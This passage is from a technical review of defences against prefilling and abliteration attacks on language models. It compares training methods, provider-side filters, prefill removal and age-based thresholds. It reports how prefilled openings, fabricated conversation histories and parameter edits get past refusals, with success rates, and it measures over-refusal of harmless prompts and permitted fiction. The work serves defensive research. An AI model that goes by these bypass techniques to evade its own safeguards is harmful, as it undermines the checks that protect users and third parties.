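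They train for the order of the tokens as well as their probabilities. If a model is about to refuse, its second- and third-ranked tokens should also begin refusals, and the next word of the harmful answer should rank far lower. To move the ranking towards this, they penalise the model during training for attending to the harmful tokens in the prefill. Kwon's experiments give some independent reason to expect this to help, since cutting a small model's attention to the prefill made it refuse more often.

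Across three open-weight models, this training reduced the average StrongREJECT score, which measures how much a reply helps with a harmful request, by a factor of 4.7 at best under the new attack. The ratio alone doesn't show how much harmful content remains. A fall from 0.94 to 0.20 and a fall from 0.47 to 0.10 would both be 4.7-fold improvements.

### Building more than one route to refusal

Coalson and Hong address a different weakness, which is that removing a single refusal direction from the activations stops most refusals in many models. They compare this to a safety system that fails open, like an electronic lock that releases when the power goes out. They wanted models to fail closed, meaning that they would keep refusing even if part of the refusal mechanism stopped working.

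Their method repeats the same steps ten times. First they find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. They then remove that direction, together with all those found in earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without them. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, each activation $a$ becomes

$$a - QQ^{\top}a$$

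during training on harmful requests. Because the model can't use its earlier routes to refusal, it has to develop another one. On harmless requests nothing is removed, and a second loss keeps the model's predictions close to the original's.

The mechanism worked as intended on Llama-3-8B. After training, removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. The researchers also trained a version in which each round removed only the latest direction. That version learned several directions too, but removing all ten raised the attack success rate to 97%, so they did not back one another up.

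Attacks made through the user's message succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, across six attacks and five models. With four earlier defences, the average success rate was between 2.1% and 11.1%, but the difference between 1.6% and the lowest of these rates was small enough to be due to chance.

Prefills were much harder to stop. The researchers prefilled replies with 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable opening. The new training reduced the average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%, and the rate was at or below 5.5% for three of the five models. But prefills still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B, which accounts for nearly four fifths of the remaining average. That model had been the most resistant of the five to attacks through the user's message, which succeeded 0.5% of the time. So a model that resists ordinary jailbreaks still needs to be tested with prefills, and having several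 routes to refusal doesn't help if a prefill can override all of them. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training aimed at prefills.

Coalson and Hong report that their models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, more than models using any of the other defences. That figure averages XSTest with a set of everyday instructions that every model answered nearly all the time. On XSTest alone, their results work out at 79.6% after training, compared with 92.4% before. The four other defences averaged between 46% and 61%. Coalson and Hong had trained on 200 other XSTest prompts, which gives their method an advantage over any defence that wasn't trained on XSTest prompts.

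### A second model for suspicious replies

*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines several defences and uses a small classifier attached to the original model to select which to use for each request. The classifier sorts requests into harmful, harmless and uncertain. Requests classified as harmful get a fixed refusal. Those classified as harmless go to a copy of the model trained with Qi and colleagues' second remedy, because the classifier often mistakes prefilled harmful requests for harmless ones.

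For uncertain requests, the original model and the retrained copy both predict each token. If their predictions are similar, the software blends them. If they differ sharply, it uses the copy's most likely token, on the assumption that the original has started to follow a harmful opening.

On Llama-3-8B, prefills of 10 to 40 tokens succeeded between 68.5% and 81.5% of the time without a defence and no more than 5.5% with the full system. When the retrained copy handled every request alone, prefills of every length succeeded only 0.6% of the time. Replacing the copy with the original model for requests that looked harmless raised the rate to about 40%. Nearly all the protection against prefills therefore comes from the older training method. The rest of the system mainly helped against other attacks. For example, an attack that hides a request inside layers of fiction succeeded 6.6% of the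 time against the copy alone and never against the full system.

The system needs extra memory for the second model. Performance on mathematics barely changed, but accuracy on database queries fell from 97.0% to 92.9% and the conversation score fell slightly. None of these tasks tests whether the system refuses permitted requests that sound alarming.

### Making refusal harder to find and remove

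People who download an open-weight model can also edit its parameters to remove the refusal direction permanently, a method called abliteration. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by making the direction hard to find. Their training makes the activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap along that direction, while other parts of the training objective preserve the model's refusals and normal answers.

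They measure the separation between the two groups as

$$d = \frac{(\mu_H-\mu_B)^2}{v_H+v_B}$$

where $\mu_H$ and $\mu_B$ are the average positions of harmful and harmless requests along the direction, and $v_H$ and $v_B$ are their variances. If the averages are 4 apart and both variances are 1, $d$ is 8. If training brings the averages to within 0.5 of each other, $d$ falls to about 0.13, and the difference between the averages no longer tells an attacker much about how the model refuses. Training repeatedly selects the requests that are still easiest to separate, so that the model can't satisfy the objective on easy cases alone.

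The new part of the method is meant to counter abliteration rather than prefilling. The method also includes Qi and colleagues' training on harmful openings, which none of the six competing defences used. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method lowered the average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.101 to 0.022 after a prefill and from 0.801 to 0.052 after the standard form of abliteration.

Brugere and colleagues also checked whether each defence had made the model useless, and several had. One competing defence reduced a small Llama model's harm score to 0.003, which would have put it near the top of a ranking by harm alone, but the model refused 86% of harmless prompts. INSEP increased refusals of harmless prompts on Qwen2.5-7B only from 5.1% to 6.4%. Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against later fine-tuning on harmful data, which could still remove the refusals.

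### How the newer defences compare

The table compares the prefilling results of the three newer systems. The XSTest averages are calculated from Coalson and Hong's results for individual models.

| Defence | Models | Prefilling before | Prefilling after | A measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalson and Hong | Five, 2–14 billion parameters | 49.6% | 21.7% | XSTest prompts answered: 92.4% to 79.6% |
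| Fang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 68.5–81.5% | 3.3–5.5% | Database-query accuracy: 97.0% to 92.9% |
| Brugere and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.101 (mean score) | 0.022 (mean score) | Harmless prompts refused: 5.1% to 6.4% |

These figures don't support a ranking. Fang and colleagues prefilled the beginnings of actual harmful answers, which push a model toward complying much more strongly than the friendly openings Brugere and colleagues used. That probably explains part of Qwen's low starting score, since Struppek and colleagues found that generic agreement rarely overcomes a refusal. All three results cover a narrower range of prefills than Struppek's study and come from models with at most 14 billion parameters.

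Across these results, prefilling success fell most when the training included harmful openings followed by refusals. Coalson and Hong's method, which didn't use such examples, left one model almost unprotected. The side effects of training on such examples are less certain. They were severe in Coalson and Hong's tests of Llama-3-8B but small in Brugere and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B, where the training objective also included terms to preserve normal answers.

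### Defending with examples in the prompt

Another approach requires no training and instead puts examples of refused requests in the prompt. Fang and colleagues included one such method, in-context defence, in their comparisons, and its results varied greatly between models. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, from 9% to 1%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell only from 70% to 64%, and plainly worded harmful requests succeeded slightly more often with the examples than without them.

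The examples also worsened performance on unrelated tasks. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on database queries fell from 97.0% to 68.5%, the largest drop from any defence in the comparison.

Examples have another disadvantage against prefills, because they show the model how to begin a reply to a harmful request and a prefill has already supplied the beginning. Examples that turn from a harmful opening to a refusal might work better, though the model would be imitating a few demonstrations rather than relying on training. The user of an open-weight model can also delete the examples.

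### Do models notice that someone else wrote their words?

A model might resist a prefill without special training if it recognised that the opening wasn't its own. Wang and colleagues distinguish between detecting inserted text and resisting it. A model detects the text if it says, when asked, that someone else wrote part of its side of the conversation. It resists the text if it doesn't end up where the text was leading.

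In tests on harmless preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 often detected inserted text without returning to its usual preference, or returned to that preference without detecting the text. Whether the two went together depended on where the text was inserted. When it was in the model's reasoning, Claude returned to its usual preference in roughly two thirds of the cases it detected and two fifths of those it didn't, judging by the reported figures. When it was at the start of the answer, as in an ordinary prefill, Claude returned to its preference in at most a fifth of the cases it detected, about the same as when it detected nothing, so recognising a prefill didn't seem to help Claude resist it.

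The content of the inserted text mattered much more. Depending on the model, the odds of departing from the text were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high when it argued against the model's usual choice as when it argued for that choice. If refusals work similarly, training that strengthens a model's disposition to refuse would help more than training it to spot insertions.

How often a model detects insertions also depends on how researchers ask. With the strongest prompting tried, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning, compared with about 35% in the main test. Warning models that their text might have been altered increased both detection and resistance, but it also led them to disown more of their own writing, which is a reason for caution about studies that give such a warning. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), for example, told models there was a 50% chance that researchers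 had written the start of the reply, then asked them to look for changes in style.

Wang and colleagues also tested longer and more realistic conversations. When earlier turns showed the assistant behaving badly, Claude Opus 4.5 labeled 88% of them as not its own. The researchers couldn't tell how often a model would wrongly disown turns it had written, because models so rarely write such material. A model might disown a turn simply because the turn describes something bad.

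Other cues were more superficial. Some models were more likely to classify a programming attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 classified nearly every programming transcript as not its own, including most of its own successes. In one case, hidden formatting tags left by the testing software revealed which messages came from elsewhere.

A more controlled test used the same conversations for 14 models and replaced some of the assistant's turns with text from other sources. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at detecting the replaced turns, scoring 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers just asked the models to continue the conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were the only ones that ever mentioned the replaced turns. In one hand-picked example, Claude Opus 4.5 refused to continue a conversation in which the assistant had boasted of committing fraud, and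 said that it would not have written those replies.

Developers therefore can't rely on a model's awareness of prefills as a defence. Wang and colleagues still recommend that developers track it, because it can distort safety tests that use prefills. A model that resisted a clumsy prefill in a test might follow a more convincing one, or continue a harmful opening that it had written itself.

### What would deeper refusal do to permitted fiction?

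None of the over-refusal results reported for these defences covers adult fiction. The studies use two sets of harmless prompts, XSTest and OR-Bench, to measure how often a model refuses requests that only look dangerous. A novelist also cares whether the model will finish a scene it was right to start.

Training on harmful openings could make this worse because it teaches a model to stop when the text it has written so far seems harmful. A permitted story can contain passages that would look harmful alone, such as a villain's threat or an explicit moment in a scene the developer allows. The training examples pair harmful openings only with harmful requests, so they don't directly teach the model to abandon a permitted story. But the harmless examples in Qi and colleagues' method were everyday instructions, which would do little to teach it to continue one. The effect on fiction therefore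 depends on how the model generalises from these examples, which only a test could establish.

Writers also have ordinary reasons to use prefills. An author who supplies the first paragraph of a love scene for the model to continue is using the same technique as someone trying to get past a refusal. A model trained to resist openings that lead towards sexual content might refuse both, even where the developer allows erotica. The refusal could also come later than before, after several paragraphs, which would disrupt a writer more than a refusal at the start.

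The training also teaches the model to refuse abruptly, which isn't always the right response. OpenAI wants its models to write a suggestive scene but leave out the explicit detail. A developer with that rule could replace the refusal in each training example with a continuation that steers the story away from explicit detail. The model would then learn to keep to the limit even deep into a reply. None of the defences described here uses this method.

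Methods that work on refusal directions may also make it harder to allow erotica in some products. Coalson and Hong make refusal hard to switch off, and Brugere and colleagues make it hard to locate. That is desirable for sexual material about real people or minors, which no customer should be able to unlock. But a company may want one product to refuse fiction about consenting adults and another to write it. If both kinds of refusal share the same reinforced mechanism, the company could find it harder to permit the fiction without weakening the other refusals. It could avoid this by leaving permitted erotica out of the harmful training data and adding it to the examples the model should answer.

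To test whether a defence also restricts permitted content, researchers could give the original and retrained models the same permitted scenes, some as plain requests and some with an opening paragraph already written. They would need to read each reply to the end and count three outcomes separately: refusals at the start, stories that break off partway, and finished stories that are tamer than the rules require. A standard over-refusal test that searches for stock phrases would catch most of the refusals, some of the unfinished stories and none of the tamer ones.

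## What can providers do outside the model?

A company that runs a model on its own servers also controls the software around it. Without retraining the model, the company can reject certain kinds of API call, check the text going in and out, and adjust what it allows based on the user's age.

### Why Claude no longer accepts prefills

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling, telling developers that a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve Claude's performance. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, the company dropped support for prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. Requests to that model and later ones, including the small Haiku 5.5 released in October, now return an error if the last message is the start of Claude's reply. Anthropic is retiring the older models that still accept prefills. It retired Opus 4.1 in August 2026 and is due to retire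 Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November.

Anthropic tells developers it made the change because newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 also calls prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". Misuse probably played a part in the decision, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

Anthropic suggests a replacement for each common use:

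| Former use of a prefill | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing JSON or a fixed set of labels | Structured outputs, which make the reply fit a format the developer defines |
| Skipping an introductory sentence | An instruction to answer directly, or software that deletes the sentence |
| Avoiding an unnecessary refusal | A clearly worded request |
| Resuming an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks Claude to continue |
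| Refreshing context in a long conversation | A reminder in the user's turn |

Most of these replacements move the caller's words from the reply to the request. The model again writes the start of its reply, so it can begin with a refusal. A novelist can still paste in half a scene and ask for the rest, but Claude may decline or start with a comment.

### What developers lost

Without prefills, developers can no longer force JSON output unless they specify its fields first. In *Bedrock (Claude 4.6) 環境における pre-fill 廃止と代替手段の整理* (2026), a developer reports that a single prefilled bracket used to be enough to start a list. When the developer tried structured outputs without naming any fields, the first attempt produced an error and a corrected version returned an empty object. Asking for JSON in the instructions worked but did not guarantee the format.

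The change was also abrupt. The developer ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that there had been no deprecation period. Existing programs kept working on older models and broke only when developers switched to a newer one. Structured outputs had left beta on Anthropic's API just a week earlier and were still in beta on Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock.

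Some programs broke although nobody had meant to use a prefill. On a Google developer forum, a thread titled *Bug* describes long Claude sessions in the company's Antigravity tool that stopped with the prefill error. Users suspected that Antigravity was leaving an unfinished assistant message at the end of conversations. One reported losing 130 paid credits and another 500. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a software framework's fix, which adds a user message whenever a conversation would otherwise end with an assistant message. This prevents the error but doesn't restore the prefill, because Claude then begins a new reply.

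### False histories still work sometimes

Callers can still send Claude a conversation containing assistant messages it didn't write, as long as the last message isn't one of them. These messages might show Claude cooperating with a harmful request. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 less vulnerable to this than other models, but not immune. Anthropic considers the method weaker than an ordinary prefill, presumably because Claude still writes the opening of its next reply.

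Anthropic still used prefilling in its own automated tests of Opus 4.6. Because customers can't prefill, it told the model scoring those tests not to count behaviour caused by prefilling towards many of the criteria. That makes sense for judging the risk from Anthropic's service. But the scores then partly depend on what the interface allows, so they aren't directly comparable with tests of open-weight models that include prefills.

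### Providers that still accept prefills

Several other companies document the feature, sometimes calling it a "prefix" or "partial mode".

| Provider | What it documents |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A beta feature that continues an assistant message supplied by the caller |
| Mistral AI | A prefix option, with role-play among its suggested uses |
| Alibaba Cloud | A partial mode, in documentation from April 2025 |
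| Huawei Cloud | Prefix completion for models it hosts, including DeepSeek's, in documentation updated in August 2026 |

DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* describes basic prefilling, and the company's *Chat Completions API* adds that callers can also supply the model's reasoning. Struppek and colleagues usually placed their prefills in that reasoning when they tested reasoning models. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* gives the example of continuing a sentence about spring, and Huawei Cloud suggests using prefixes to complete stories and poems. MemberJunction also lists Groq, which hosts other companies' models, as accepting prefills.

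Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases* lists protection against jailbreaks as one use of prefixes. A business that writes the opening of every reply can use it to keep the model within the business's rules, much as Qi and colleagues made base models safer by supplying the start of a refusal. This protection depends on the business, not its users, controlling the opening. Anthropic's ban on prefills prevents both the protective use and the harmful one.

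DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba have released many of their models' parameters, so they would gain less than Anthropic by withdrawing prefills. Anyone blocked by their services could download one of those models and prefill it themselves.

Anthropic has also moved away from completion-style prompting. Its old Text Completions interface took the whole conversation as a single string, according to Anthropic's guide to the replacement, so a caller could write the start of Claude's reply after the label that opened its turn. Anthropic deprecated the interface, then removed it from its Python software in August 2026.

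### Filters on requests and replies

A filter is a separate program, usually a classifier, that checks text and either allows or blocks it. An input filter checks the request before the model answers, so it has to predict what kind of reply will follow. This is difficult when a request for a love scene could lead to either a tame story or an explicit one. An output filter checks the reply itself.

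An output filter gives each reply $y$ a score $s(y)$ and blocks the reply if the score reaches a threshold $T$. The score depends only on the text, so the same reply gets the same score whether the model chose its own opening, continued a prefill or answered without a chat template. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* notes that companies already use classifiers to catch other attacks and could use them against prefill attacks.

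An output filter can block harmful replies, but it doesn't restore the model's refusal. Suppose a model normally complies with 1.8% of a certain kind of request, but with 90% after a prefill, and the filter misses 5% of the harmful replies. Harmful text then reaches the caller in 0.09% of cases without the prefill and 4.5% with it. The filter cuts both rates by a factor of 20, but harmful text is still 50 times as likely to get through with the prefill as without it.

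The filter also has to check the whole reply, including any prefilled text. If a caller prefills the explicit half of a scene and the filter checks only the model's continuation, the continuation may look harmless. The same problem arises if the service shows the caller a reasoning model's reasoning but filters only the final answer.

Holding back a reply until the filter has read it all protects the user but makes them wait. Checking the text as it arrives is faster, but the user may see part of a scene before the filter stops it. Anthropic does both kinds of blocking, and its billing depends partly on when the block happens. In September 2026 it resumed charging for blocks that come before any output in three categories, because it had measured few false positives in them. The three include biology but not sexual content. Blocks before any output in the other categories remain free, which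 suggests that Anthropic is less sure of its accuracy in some of them.

Customers can add their own input filter. With a feature called inference hooks, a business using Claude Enterprise can have each prompt sent to its own security server, and Anthropic waits for the server's reply before letting Claude respond. A business could use this to block sexual requests that Anthropic allows.

### How often filters are wrong

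The graders that researchers use to measure attack success are much like output filters, so their error rates give a rough idea of how accurate a filter would be. The best grader in Gao's comparison caught about 97% of the harmful replies but, judging by its precision, also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones.

Those errors would matter far more in ordinary use, where harmful replies are rarer. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 replies are harmful. The same filter would block about 97 of them, along with about 1,560 of the 9,900 harmless replies, so only around 6% of the blocked replies would be harmful. Ordinary conversation is probably easier to classify than the replies in a jailbreak study, so the filter should make fewer errors in a real service. But even a false positive rate of 1% would block 99 harmless replies along with the 97 harmful ones.

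Using an input filter and an output filter together would reduce misses. If they miss 20% and 10% of harmful cases and their errors are independent, only 2% get past both. False positives would add up, though, with rates of 3% and 2% combining to almost 5%. The misses are also unlikely to be independent, since a fictional setting that confuses one classifier may well confuse the other.

### Severity levels for sexual content

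Some filters return a severity level instead of a yes or no. For example, a scale for sexual content might run from 0 (none) to 3 (graphic description), with romance at 1 and suggestive scenes at 2. A publisher of romance novels could allow everything up to level 2, while a homework app might allow only level 0. The provider could let customers choose a stricter level than its default, but not a looser one.

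A filter that measures only detail would also block some medical answers about sexual health, because an accurate description of intercourse can be as detailed as a graphic scene.

Severity is also the wrong measure for sexual material about real people or minors. The rules for such material depend on who the text is about, and a mildly worded passage about a real person could score only 1 for severity. Even a separate check for this material would be difficult, because a name alone may not show whether a character is a private individual.

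### What age checks add

When a company allows the same scene for adults but not for teenagers, even a perfect text filter can't decide whether to block it. The filter needs to know who is reading. If a provider has an estimate of the user's age, it can use two thresholds:

$$\text{block the reply if } s(y) \geq T_{\text{adult}} \text{ for adults, or } s(y) \geq T_{\text{minor}} \text{ for minors}$$

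with $T_{\text{minor}}$ set lower. ChatGPT's rules for adults and teenagers differ in this way, though they also restrict romantic role-play for teenagers.

A provider can set a threshold in the software around the model, where it applies whatever the model does. If the only protection is an instruction telling the model that the user is 15, a prefill might overcome the resulting refusal, as it might any other.

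Age checks misclassify some users. A service might have a million accounts, 50,000 of them belonging to minors, and estimate age from how people use it. If its system misses 10% of the minors and misclassifies 3% of the adults, 5,000 minors get the adult setting and 28,500 adults get the teenage one. Making the system stricter would miss fewer minors but misclassify more adults. Those adults could prove their age with an identity document, but some won't want to give one to a company that also stores their sexual conversations.

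When a provider sells access through an API, the business that built the app has to check ages itself and choose the right filter setting. Since October 2026, Anthropic has let these businesses identify which customer each request is for. If a customer breaks the rules, Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer instead of the whole business, but the identification doesn't verify the customer's age.

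### Open-weight models

All these controls run in software outside the model, so anyone who downloads the model can leave them out, including the filter and the age check. Prefilling is also easy, because ordinary software for running models supports it. *Prefilling assistant message in openai compatible API* (matteoserva, 2025) added the feature to llama.cpp, a free program for running models on one's own computer, with support for prefilling the model's reasoning.

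A company hosting an open-weight model can still filter what its own customers receive. This may be enough for a business that wants to keep erotica out of its product, and the model's developer can help by publishing a filter with the model. But users can avoid the filter by running the model elsewhere.

Developers need to test an open-weight model without the protections their own service would provide. They should try prefills and prompts that omit the chat template, and they should also test copies fine-tuned or edited to stop refusing.

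Anthropic could stop new models from accepting prefills and retire the old ones, but the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw the copies already in use when it finds a weakness. Before release, it is safest to assume that some users will remove the refusals completely, so the decision to release should depend mainly on what the model can do without them.

The risk that someone will remove a released model's refusals may be acceptable for fiction about consenting adults, since erotica is already widely available. It is much harder to accept for sexual material about real people or minors. Removing such material from the training data would give more lasting protection than refusals alone, because the model would be less able to produce it. This protection is incomplete because someone could fine-tune the model on new examples, and a model may be able to combine things it learned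 separately. If tests show that the model still readily produces prohibited material without its refusals, the developer has a strong reason to keep the parameters private and offer access only through a service it controls.
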